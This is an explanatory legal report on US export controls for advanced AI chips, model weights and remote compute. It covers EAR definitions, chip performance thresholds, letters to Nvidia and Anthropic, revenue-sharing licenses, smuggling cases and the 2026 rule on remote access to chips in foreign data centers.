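# Export controls on AI chips and models compared with informal release restrictions: legal authority, precedent and gaps

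## The two kinds of restriction and the terms of export law

The United States limits access to advanced artificial intelligence in two ways. Export law requires a government license before a chip, a file or a piece of technology reaches certain foreigners, and a company that ignores the requirement risks prosecution. Under informal restrictions, a developer holds a model back from the public by choice or because officials asked, though no such law requires it to.

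Both kinds of restriction occurred in June 2026. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

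Two weeks later OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would give a small group of trusted partners access to its new GPT-5.6 models before the general public. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI describes that arrangement as voluntary, whereas Anthropic had no choice.

The effect on most would-be users was much the same, in that they could not use a new model. An order and a request differ in who may impose the limit, what it can cover, what happens to a company that refuses, and who can challenge it in court.

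### What moves

A restriction can apply to a chip, a model's weights or the use of a model over the internet. A chip is a physical good, so once it is shipped across a border, usually inside a server, the seller no longer has it.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, stored in a file. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. Sending weights over a network or on a drive copies them, so the sender still has the original.

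A hosted model runs on the provider's computers. Users send questions and receive answers, but the weights stay on those computers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users never see the model's weights, architecture or source code. Rented chips work in a similar way. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data center without receiving the chips.

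Export law governs transfers of items, which makes it hard to apply to remote use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department office that runs export controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. According to WilmerHale, BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the seller ships or transmits no commodity, software or technology to the customer.

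### The acts that count as exports

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and issues its rules as the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The rules cover much more than goods leaving a US port. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines the following acts; the examples are illustrations.

| Term | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | An item leaves the United States by shipment or transmission, in any manner | A company emails a design file from Texas to Germany |
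| Reexport | An item under the EAR goes from one foreign country to another | A dealer in Singapore sends US-made servers to Malaysia |
| In-country transfer | The end user or end use changes within one foreign country | A Malaysian data center sells its servers to a local firm |
| Deemed export | Someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States | A manager in Ohio gives an unpublished design to a colleague on a work visa |
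| Deemed reexport | Someone abroad releases technology or source code to a national of a third country | A Dutch firm shows US technology to a Brazilian engineer in the Netherlands |

Commerce used nearly all of these terms on June 26, when it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved entities. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), lifted the license requirement for exports, reexports and in-country transfers, "including deemed exports and reexports".

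A deemed export requires a "release". Under BIS's definition, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone exchanges technology or source code with a foreign person in speech or writing. Passing on a password or decryption key can need the same authorization as passing on the material it unlocks.

"Technology" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, roughly information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Source code is the version of a program that programmers write and read, and object code is the version that computers run. Sending object code abroad is an export, but giving it to someone inside the United States is not a deemed export.

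US citizens and green-card holders count as US persons, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports*. For anyone else, BIS uses the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian.

An exclusion for encrypted data matters to companies that store files in the cloud. Sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it, nobody gives a third party the means to decrypt it, and the owner does not intentionally store it in Country Group D:5, the group of countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia.

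### How an exporter decides whether it needs a license

BIS's *Steps overview* introduces a 29-step procedure, but there are only a few main questions. The exporter first asks whether the item is subject to the EAR. As a rule, all items in the United States are, and so are all US-origin items anywhere in the world.

The EAR does not cover munitions, which the State Department controls, or certain nuclear exports, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department control. It also excludes most published information and software. BIS treats information or software as published once the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on, for instance from an open website. An exporter whose item and activity both fall outside the EAR has no duties under it.

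Foreign-made goods come under the EAR by two routes. The first applies when a product contains controlled US parts or software above a threshold, generally 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for the most heavily embargoed destinations, such as Cuba and Iran. For some items BIS sets no threshold, so any amount counts.

The other route is a foreign direct product rule, which covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. A chip from a factory in Taiwan may contain no American parts and still be subject to the EAR because of the machines that made it. BIS has written several of these rules, and each combines a test of how the item was made with a test of where it is going or who will use it.

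An item subject to the EAR does not necessarily need a license. The exporter next looks for it on the Commerce Control List, where every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. A D in place of the A would mean software, and an E would mean technology. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99. Exporters may classify their own items, but BIS holds them responsible for mistakes.

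In January 2025 BIS created ECCN 4E091, an entry that controlled the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. BIS removed the entry on November 19, 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), so model weights no longer have a listing of their own.

For a listed item, the exporter next checks the reasons for control in the item's ECCN against a chart of countries to see whether the destination triggers a license requirement. In a deemed export, the destination is the foreign person's country. The exporter must also check the parties involved against BIS's Entity List, which names organizations that face extra license requirements, and its denial orders, which bar named parties from dealing in US exports.

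An end-use control is a license requirement that depends on what someone will do with an item, or who will do it, and it can apply even to items that are not on the list. A recent example is BIS's rule on remote access to chips, in force since November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center serving companies that are based, or whose parent is based, in a D:5 country or Macau. The requirement applies above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in the US chip rules. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can come under the control if their use changes.

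BIS can restrict one company without writing a general rule by sending it an is-informed letter, which tells the company that it now needs a license for specified transactions. According to Just Security, Commerce has done this fairly regularly for sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. Nvidia received such letters in 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The letter to Anthropic was also an is-informed letter. These letters let BIS act quickly and confidentially, but other companies may learn what BIS requires only if a letter becomes public.

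To decide whether a license is necessary, the exporter checks the transaction against ten general prohibitions. The first three concern controlled items, foreign goods with US content and foreign direct products, and for most countries they depend on the item's classification and destination. The other seven apply to everything subject to the EAR, listed or not, and cover matters such as denial orders, prohibited end uses, embargoes and going ahead with a deal despite knowing of a violation. With 4E091 gone, the end-use controls and is-informed letters in this second group are the obvious tools left for requiring a license for model weights, unless BIS writes a new list entry.

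A license exception may still remove the license requirement. Exceptions are permissions that BIS has written in advance, and BIS limits some of them by country or type of item. They generally do not lift the last seven prohibitions. If no exception fits, the exporter has to apply for a license and wait for a decision. BIS says that only "a relatively small percentage" of exports and reexports under the EAR need an application.

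Section 1760 of ECRA sets the penalties for violations. A willful violation is a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. In a civil case, Commerce can impose a penalty of up to $300,000 per violation (adjusted for inflation to $374,474 in 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Commerce can also revoke licenses and bar a violator from exporting, which could cost a company with many foreign customers far more than the fine.

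### Three informal forms

An informal restriction involves no control list, no license application and no statutory penalty for changing course. In the simplest form, a developer sets its own limit and can drop it. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release. HSF Kramer recounts that Anthropic gave access to a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies, and to the US government, under a program named Project Glasswing.

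With a one-off government request, officials rather than the developer propose the restriction, but the developer still carries it out. The GPT-5.6 preview is an example. OpenAI told the government which partners were taking part and said it planned general availability within weeks. The request applied only to that launch.

The third form is a standing voluntary review, in which the government offers the same procedure to any developer with a qualifying model. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for one. Developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it more widely. The order uses that term for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Under its terms, the order creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

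HSF Kramer questions how voluntary such a review can be, and the dates give some reason to. Anthropic had shown the government its model before release and worked with officials on the risks, but Commerce still imposed export controls on the model ten days after the executive order. A developer that declines a request breaks no export rule, but it now knows that an is-informed letter can follow.

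The two approaches also divide users differently. The June license requirement was based on nationality and formally did not apply to Americans, though in practice they lost access too. A list of trusted partners gives access only to those named on it, so it excludes most Americans as well as most foreigners.

### One engineer, three cases

Suppose a chip company sends the unpublished design of a new AI processor to one of its engineers in California, a Chinese citizen on a work visa. The design is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States and unpublished. It counts as technology because it is information for producing a chip, and sending it to her counts as a release because it is a written exchange. The company has therefore made a deemed export to China. Whether it needed a license depends on the design's ECCN, what that entry requires for China, and the available exceptions.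 Some license requirements do not apply to deemed exports.

Now suppose she works for an AI developer and copies a model's weights to her laptop with her manager's permission. This also fits the definition of a deemed export, though slightly less certainly. Harvard Law Review considers access to weights "probably a technology release", since weights and architecture together make up the working model. This conclusion depends on treating weights as technology. If a court instead saw them as something like object code, giving them to her in California would not be a deemed export, but flying to Shanghai with the laptop would still be an ordinary export.

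Even if the copy is a deemed export, the developer may not need a license for it, because weights have no entry of their own on the control list. An end-use control or an is-informed letter could still require one. The June 12 letter imposed a license requirement for Anthropic's own foreign employees, until Commerce exempted them for Mythos 5 on June 26, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

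In the last case the engineer types a question to a hosted model in her browser and gets an answer, but no weights or source code. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. But Commerce treated such access as a release in the June letter, and an Anthropic customer has sued over it. If Commerce is right, the developer must go through the remaining questions about her country, her purpose and any exception; otherwise, answering her is not an export and needs no license.

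## How export controls on AI chips work

Chips are the only part of AI for which BIS has fully developed export controls. They have their own entries on the control list, with numerical thresholds, and BIS has published policies for deciding license applications. But some of the largest decisions about chip sales were made through private letters and negotiated deals.

### The list entries and the arithmetic

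ECCN 3A090 covers AI chips, and 4A090 covers the computers, circuit boards and components that contain them. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the thresholds for the strongest group, 3A090.a. The November 2026 rule kept these thresholds.

| Entry | Covers | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | The most powerful AI chips | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density of 5.92 or more |
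| 3A090.b | Chips one step down | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.c | High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip | More than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter |
| 4A090 | Computers and assemblies | Contains a chip that meets the matching part of 3A090 |

Total processing performance combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on:

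TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The formula includes a factor of 2 because each step consists of two operations. Manufacturers usually advertise the doubled figure, so an exporter can multiply that figure by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Speeds that depend on skipping zeros in the data do not count.

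Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800, more than three times the 3A090.a threshold. It performs twice as many 8-bit operations a second, which gives the same TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate, that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, or 16,000 each.

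Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with three-dimensional transistors. The H100 measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19. The density test is meant to cover small chips that a buyer could connect in large numbers. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 on 300 square millimeters has a density of 6.7 and falls under 3A090.a. If the same chip measured 800 square millimeters, its density would be 2.5 and it would fall outside both groups.

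Many chips and servers already had a different ECCN, often because they perform encryption. According to the law firm Willkie, BIS added ".z" paragraphs to nine other entries in October 2023 so that an exporter who looks up a server under its encryption entry still finds the AI chip control there. A note to 3A090 excludes less powerful chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, which keeps most gaming hardware off the list.

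### One H100, three destinations

Whether a US exporter needs a license to ship AI chips can depend on where the buyer is headquartered. A distributor can ship H100s to an ordinary German buyer without a license, but it needs one if the buyer is the Frankfurt branch of a company headquartered in Beijing, and BIS reviews that application with a presumption of denial. This headquarters test dates from 2023, and Wise (2026) reports in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* that BIS reaffirmed it in May 2026.

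A shipment to Malaysia has required a license since November 19, 2026, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files the required reports. BIS decides license applications case by case. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that BIS will also weigh how effective the destination's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement.

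The distributor always needs a license for China. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse the license. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS now reviews exports case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H100 and newer H200 are within both limits, but its B200 exceeds the TPP limit, at about 36,000.

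The applicant has to meet a long list of conditions:

- US customers must not face delays because of the sale, and it must not take factory capacity away from chips meant for them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
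- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each batch before it leaves.

The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States. Sending the same H100s to China from a warehouse in Singapore is a reexport, and BIS still presumes it will refuse a license.

Chip designs are controlled less strictly than chips in one respect, because these license requirements do not apply to deemed exports, which are releases of technology to foreign nationals inside the United States (*Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, as of June 2026). A US company could share 3A090 design data with a Chinese engineer in California without a license under that section, but would need one to email the same file to Shanghai.

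### Is the United Arab Emirates covered?

Law firms gave different lists of the destinations in the November rule. Morrison Foerster listed five new countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight named those five and the United Arab Emirates.

Chip exports to the UAE generally need a license, a requirement that predates the November rule. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a more favorable country group, which could have ended the license requirement for chips. The notice, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), kept the requirement but exempted UAE government agencies, two UAE-based AI companies, and a list of approved US companies with their local subsidiaries. The two UAE companies must become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again.

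Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that the November rule preserved this arrangement and that BIS presumes approval for everyone else in the UAE. By its count, the number of countries where any buyer needs a license rose from about 40 to about 45. The UAE was already covered before the rule, and its terms are much easier than China's.

### A series of repairs

The first rule came on October 7, 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), it controlled advanced chips, computers containing them and certain chip-making items. The rule covered a chip only if it both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which kept the computing speed of its best products but exchanged data more slowly.

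In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and introduced performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also began to require licenses for exports to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes that exporters now had to notify BIS before shipping certain chips just below the restricted threshold. Nvidia again designed a chip to fit the new limits. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370, just under the 2,400 threshold for 3A090.b, and its performance density of 2.9 is also too low to trigger the controls. But it has more memory bandwidth than the H100, which matters when a trained model is answering users.

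The next problem was the diversion of chips through other countries. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to export the most powerful chips anywhere in the world and also covered some model weights. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule, but on May 13 BIS announced that it would not enforce it.

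BIS did not remove the rule from the regulations until November 2026. For eighteen months, the regulations required a license to export an H100 to Brazil, but BIS had announced that it would not enforce the requirement. Exporters had to rely on a press release and later guidance, rather than the regulations, to know what they could ship.

The November 2026 rule replaced the worldwide requirement with a narrower one. Commerce chose the five new countries because it found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS can add other countries later. The rule also introduced the control on data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

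BIS could make each of these changes quickly because ECRA exempts its rules from the usual notice-and-comment period. Companies often learned of a new requirement on the day it took effect or shortly before.

### Foundries and chip designers

Most companies that design AI chips have them made by a foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan. A packaging company may then assemble the finished part. A foundry can measure a chip, but it may not know who the real customer is. In late 2024, analysts found silicon made by TSMC inside an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List. TSMC had apparently made it for a different customer.

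BIS responded in January 2025 by reversing the burden of proof for advanced logic chips, roughly those made with processes of 16 nanometers or smaller. BIS presumes that any such chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for a data center, even if the customer says it is for a phone. This US rule applies to a Taiwanese foundry through the foreign direct product rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) lists three ways to overcome the presumption. BIS can individually approve the chip's designer, the designer can qualify as authorized by meeting published criteria, or an approved packaging company can vouch for the chip. The company's statement rests largely on the transistor count, since a chip with relatively few transistors cannot be a powerful AI processor.

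The November 2026 rule narrowed these routes for designers based in the riskier countries, including the five newly added ones. It also requires foundries and packaging companies to get a license before transferring a 3A090.a chip anywhere in the world, unless its designer is approved or authorized. Holland & Knight points out that designers from Israel cannot qualify as authorized, so an Israeli start-up that has ordered AI chips in Taiwan may be unable to collect them until BIS approves it by name, even though Israel is a US ally.

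### Letters to Nvidia

The government imposed the first controls by letter. On August 26, 2022, it told Nvidia that the company needed a license to send A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. Nvidia disclosed this to investors a few days later. The general rule followed six weeks after the letter.

The H20 letter of April 2025 went further by restricting a chip that was legal under every published threshold. The government told Nvidia that it needed an export license for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or its speed in exchanging data. The 3A090 test for processors used neither measure. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

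BIS did not amend the list afterwards, but its January 2026 policy on the H200 used memory bandwidth as a published criterion. The standard had first appeared in a confidential letter nine months earlier. It was now part of the regulations, although there it helped BIS decide which sales it might approve.

A letter can stop shipments before buyers have time to stockpile, but Nvidia had no warning that meeting the published limits would not be enough to keep shipping. AMD also received a letter about its MI308 chip.

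### Licenses in return for revenue

In August 2025 the government reversed its position on the H20. Nvidia and AMD would receive licenses for China and would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the sales. Nvidia told investors that month that officials expected the payment but the government had published no regulation requiring it. In December President Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the H200, with the government receiving 25 percent.

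Section 1756 of ECRA appears to forbid such a payment, because it bars the government from charging a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a license application. A payment that a company must promise before it gets a license closely fits that wording. The government could reply that the charge applies to later sales, not to the application, and that the companies agreed to it. But accepting that argument would let the government avoid the ban by collecting its fee later.

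The Constitution is a second obstacle because its Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State." In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo. The Court held that the government may charge exporters for a service, but the amount must match their use of it. A charge of 15 percent of revenue is unrelated to the cost of reviewing a license.

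When reporters asked about the arrangement in August 2025, the White House said that Commerce was still working out its legality and mechanics. The conditions BIS set for the H200 in January 2026 include no payment. Instead, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes, the new license policy coincided with higher US tariffs on chips covered by the same performance thresholds.

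The laboratory testing requirement connects the two measures. Taiwanese factories make the H200, so the chips must enter the United States for testing before they go to China. The government can then collect the 25 percent as an import duty, which the Export Clause does not mention.

This is a much stronger legal position than the 2025 deal, but it is still open to challenge because courts have sometimes judged a charge by its effect rather than its name. In *Fairbank v. United States* (1901), the Supreme Court treated a stamp tax on export shipping documents as a tax on the exports themselves. A challenger could argue that the tariff is also a tax on exports, since the chips enter the country only to be re-exported.

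The arrangement may survive because it is unclear who would challenge it in court. Nvidia and AMD would rather pay than lose the licenses, and members of the public who dislike the policy would struggle to show that it harmed them personally, as federal courts require.

The payments also weaken the security argument for the controls. If the H20 is too dangerous to sell to China, taking a share of the revenue does not make the sale safer. The administration's better argument is that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. If that is right, the sales would make sense without any payment.

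### Smuggling and enforcement

Nobody knows how many controlled chips reach China illegally. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, put the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied on press reports and other indirect evidence, so the wide range is probably more reliable than the median.

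Prosecutions show that an illegal trade in chips exists, but not how large it is. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. On the day of the Justice Department's announcement, President Trump said he would open H200 sales, so one of the chips in the Texas case was about to become available by license.

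The largest suspected case of chip diversion to China involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centers in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Megaspeed denies diverting any to China, and the case had not led to a finding of wrongdoing by November 2026. Commerce officials faced criticism for failing to act. The government had reportedly hidden trackers in some chip shipments to see where they went.

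BIS relies on exporters and foreign governments for much of the daily checking because it has few officers abroad. Recent rules therefore require foundries to vouch for their customers and H200 buyers to screen theirs, and a license for Malaysia depends in part on how well Malaysia enforces its own law. If those parties do their checks badly, BIS may find out only after the chips are gone.

### Do the controls slow China?

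Nvidia's legal H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025, nearly all of it before the letter arrived, to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, when licenses were available again. At 15 percent, the government's share of the October quarter's sales would have been $7.5 million. By then, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip, which was a bigger obstacle than US law. Allowing H200 sales also appears to have led to little trade so far, since The Tech Portal describes the licensed shipments as limited.

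Estimates of total capacity suggest a large American lead. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance of the 500 systems in their data, and China had 15 percent. The data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to disclose their systems. The study also sorted systems by location, so it counted a data center in Malaysia as Malaysian even if all its customers were Chinese.

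The controls may not have caused the gap, since American companies also spent far more on data centers. The behavior of Chinese companies is better evidence. Reuters reported in November 2026 that they were trying to secure capacity at overseas data centers before the new rule arrived. They would have had little reason to hurry if they had good domestic alternatives.

Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but Nvidia did lose sales and Huawei did benefit. BIS also seemed to take the competition seriously. That month, it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export law, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's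 *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports.

The controls move Chinese demand toward Huawei, but they also limit how much Huawei can make, because they cover chip-making equipment and high-bandwidth memory. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The median estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024 is 70 percent of that maximum. If Kessler was right, stopping smuggling would have mattered almost as much as limiting Huawei's production. But his figure was an estimate given in defense of his own policy, and it will soon be out of date if Chinese factories improve.

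The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long Chinese production will stay limited. If Chinese chipmakers need many years to catch up, the controls give the United States more time, though American companies lose sales. If they need only a few, American companies will have given up the Chinese market to a competitor that can then sell its chips in Malaysia and Brazil without a BIS license.

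## Remote use of chips in foreign data centers

For several years, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced AI chips could rent them abroad without bringing any into China. For example, a data center in Malaysia could buy H100s and sell computing time on them to a customer in Shenzhen. The customer sent its data and programs over the internet and got a trained model back.

*BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became four of the ten largest importers of the most advanced US AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. Smugglers probably moved some of those chips on to China, but companies had less reason to smuggle chips if they could rent them, apparently legally. Representative Josh Gottheimer complained in June 2026 that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy", according to *Cloud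 bill targets China AI loophole* (IANS, 2026). He and a Republican colleague had introduced a bill to let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

### Three opinions on cloud computing

The legal case for renting rested on three BIS advisory opinions. In October 2008 a company asked BIS about firms that let customers store data or run programs on the firms' computers. BIS replied in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity is a service and not in itself an export. The provider would still need any required license to send controlled software or technology to a customer. Nixon Peabody (2011) pointed out that this made the user responsible for compliance. If an engineer stores a controlled design on a foreign server, the engineer is the exporter, not the cloud company.

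The next opinion, which BIS's *Advisory Opinions* dates to January 11, 2011, concerned foreign nationals who work for cloud providers as system administrators and may see customers' controlled technology while maintaining the machines. BIS concluded that the provider makes no deemed export if they do, because it is not the exporter of its customers' technology.

In November 2014 BIS considered online stores whose customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it. It found that technology might be exported this way but that "there is no export of software", as quoted in Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*. The blog called this view literalist, since a foreign user gets almost the same benefit as from an installed copy.

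According to DeButts (2014), this completed the explanation of how providers could legally serve foreign customers without export authorization. Companies also had little other guidance. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that BIS was the only main US export agency with formal guidance on cloud computing. An advisory opinion answers one company's question and does not amend the regulations, but BIS left these opinions in place while a large industry developed around them.

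All three opinions came years before the first AI chip controls. They dealt with what a provider does for its customers and left open whether BIS could restrict chip sales to a provider because of who its customers were.

When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it also warned exporters about supplying chips to data centers that train AI models for Chinese-headquartered companies. In a policy statement described in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS called this a red flag for prohibited weapons or military-intelligence uses. Ordinary commercial rental of these chips still appeared to be lawful.

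### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would extend ECRA, which already covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, to remote access. BIS could then require a license to use a controlled chip over a network, even if nobody shipped or transferred the chip.

The bill had not become law when BIS issued its own remote-access rule in November. The bill will expire when the outgoing Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it and the president signs it first.

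BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill. WilmerHale infers that the agency thought it needed a change in the statute, and the firm doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the November rule. BIS's support for the bill is awkward for the agency, but it does not settle whether BIS already had the authority. Courts usually give little weight to bills that Congress failed to enact, and an agency may seek a new law simply to remove doubt. The bill would also give BIS broader power than it claimed in November, so BIS could have needed the bill for some rentals but not others.

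Congress may settle part of the dispute through legislation. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defense bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centers. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

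### Section 744.24

The November rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads that unusual wording as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

The section requires a license for covered items when the exporter knows they are going to a foreign data center that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The covered items are the chips and computers in 3A090 and 4A090, the matching ".z" entries, and related software and technology. The section does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

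Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips these customers can access. At 15,800 TPP per H100, the threshold of 12,000,000 equals roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips each. With Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, which hold 72 chips per rack, it takes five racks to exceed the threshold.

WilmerHale calls this threshold notably low, and the AI Diffusion Rule had allowed more than twice as much per customer each year without a license. It is still high enough to allow a company to train a large model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours. The H800 computes as fast as the H100, so a company renting 750 H100s could repeat that run in a little over five months without reaching the threshold.

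An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster between buildings. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which are networked, even if only digitally, to share resources and workloads as a unified whole. The total also appears to include chips rented by different customers. Two unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 400 H100s in the same data center would together exceed the 12 million threshold, but one company renting 400 from each of two unconnected operators would not put either data center over it.

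The words "to or for" extend the control to intermediaries. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that data center capacity rented by a Singaporean company with no Chinese owner, for example, still counts if that company is training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one.

### What the exporter must find out

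"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot protect itself by failing to ask. BIS expects the exporter to obtain information about the data center's customer checks, including whether Chinese or other D:5 persons directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter has knowledge unless the exporter resolves the problem before shipping.

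Holland & Knight notes that these checks go further than the headquarters test because they cover control as well as ownership. A start-up based in Singapore might pass the headquarters test even though its Chinese founder controls it through voting rights. BIS wants the exporter to learn about such cases so that companies cannot avoid the rule by reorganizing.

If a data center starts to provide restricted access above the threshold after the chips are sold, its owner or operator needs a license, even if it had no part in importing them. An exporter that ships without a license must warn the recipient of this requirement in advance, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS can also impose the requirement by is-informed letter.

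No license exceptions apply unless BIS provides otherwise, but BIS reviews applications case by case. A data center that wants to rent H100s to a Chinese company's Frankfurt branch may therefore have a better chance of getting a license than the branch would if it tried to buy them.

The rule exempts computing used only for a "commercial recommender system" if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Such a system ranks, filters or suggests products or content, for example for an online store or social media company. A Chinese video app could use thousands of rented chips to choose clips for its viewers, but it would lose the exemption if the same system also wrote captions, because the definition excludes any system that generates new content.

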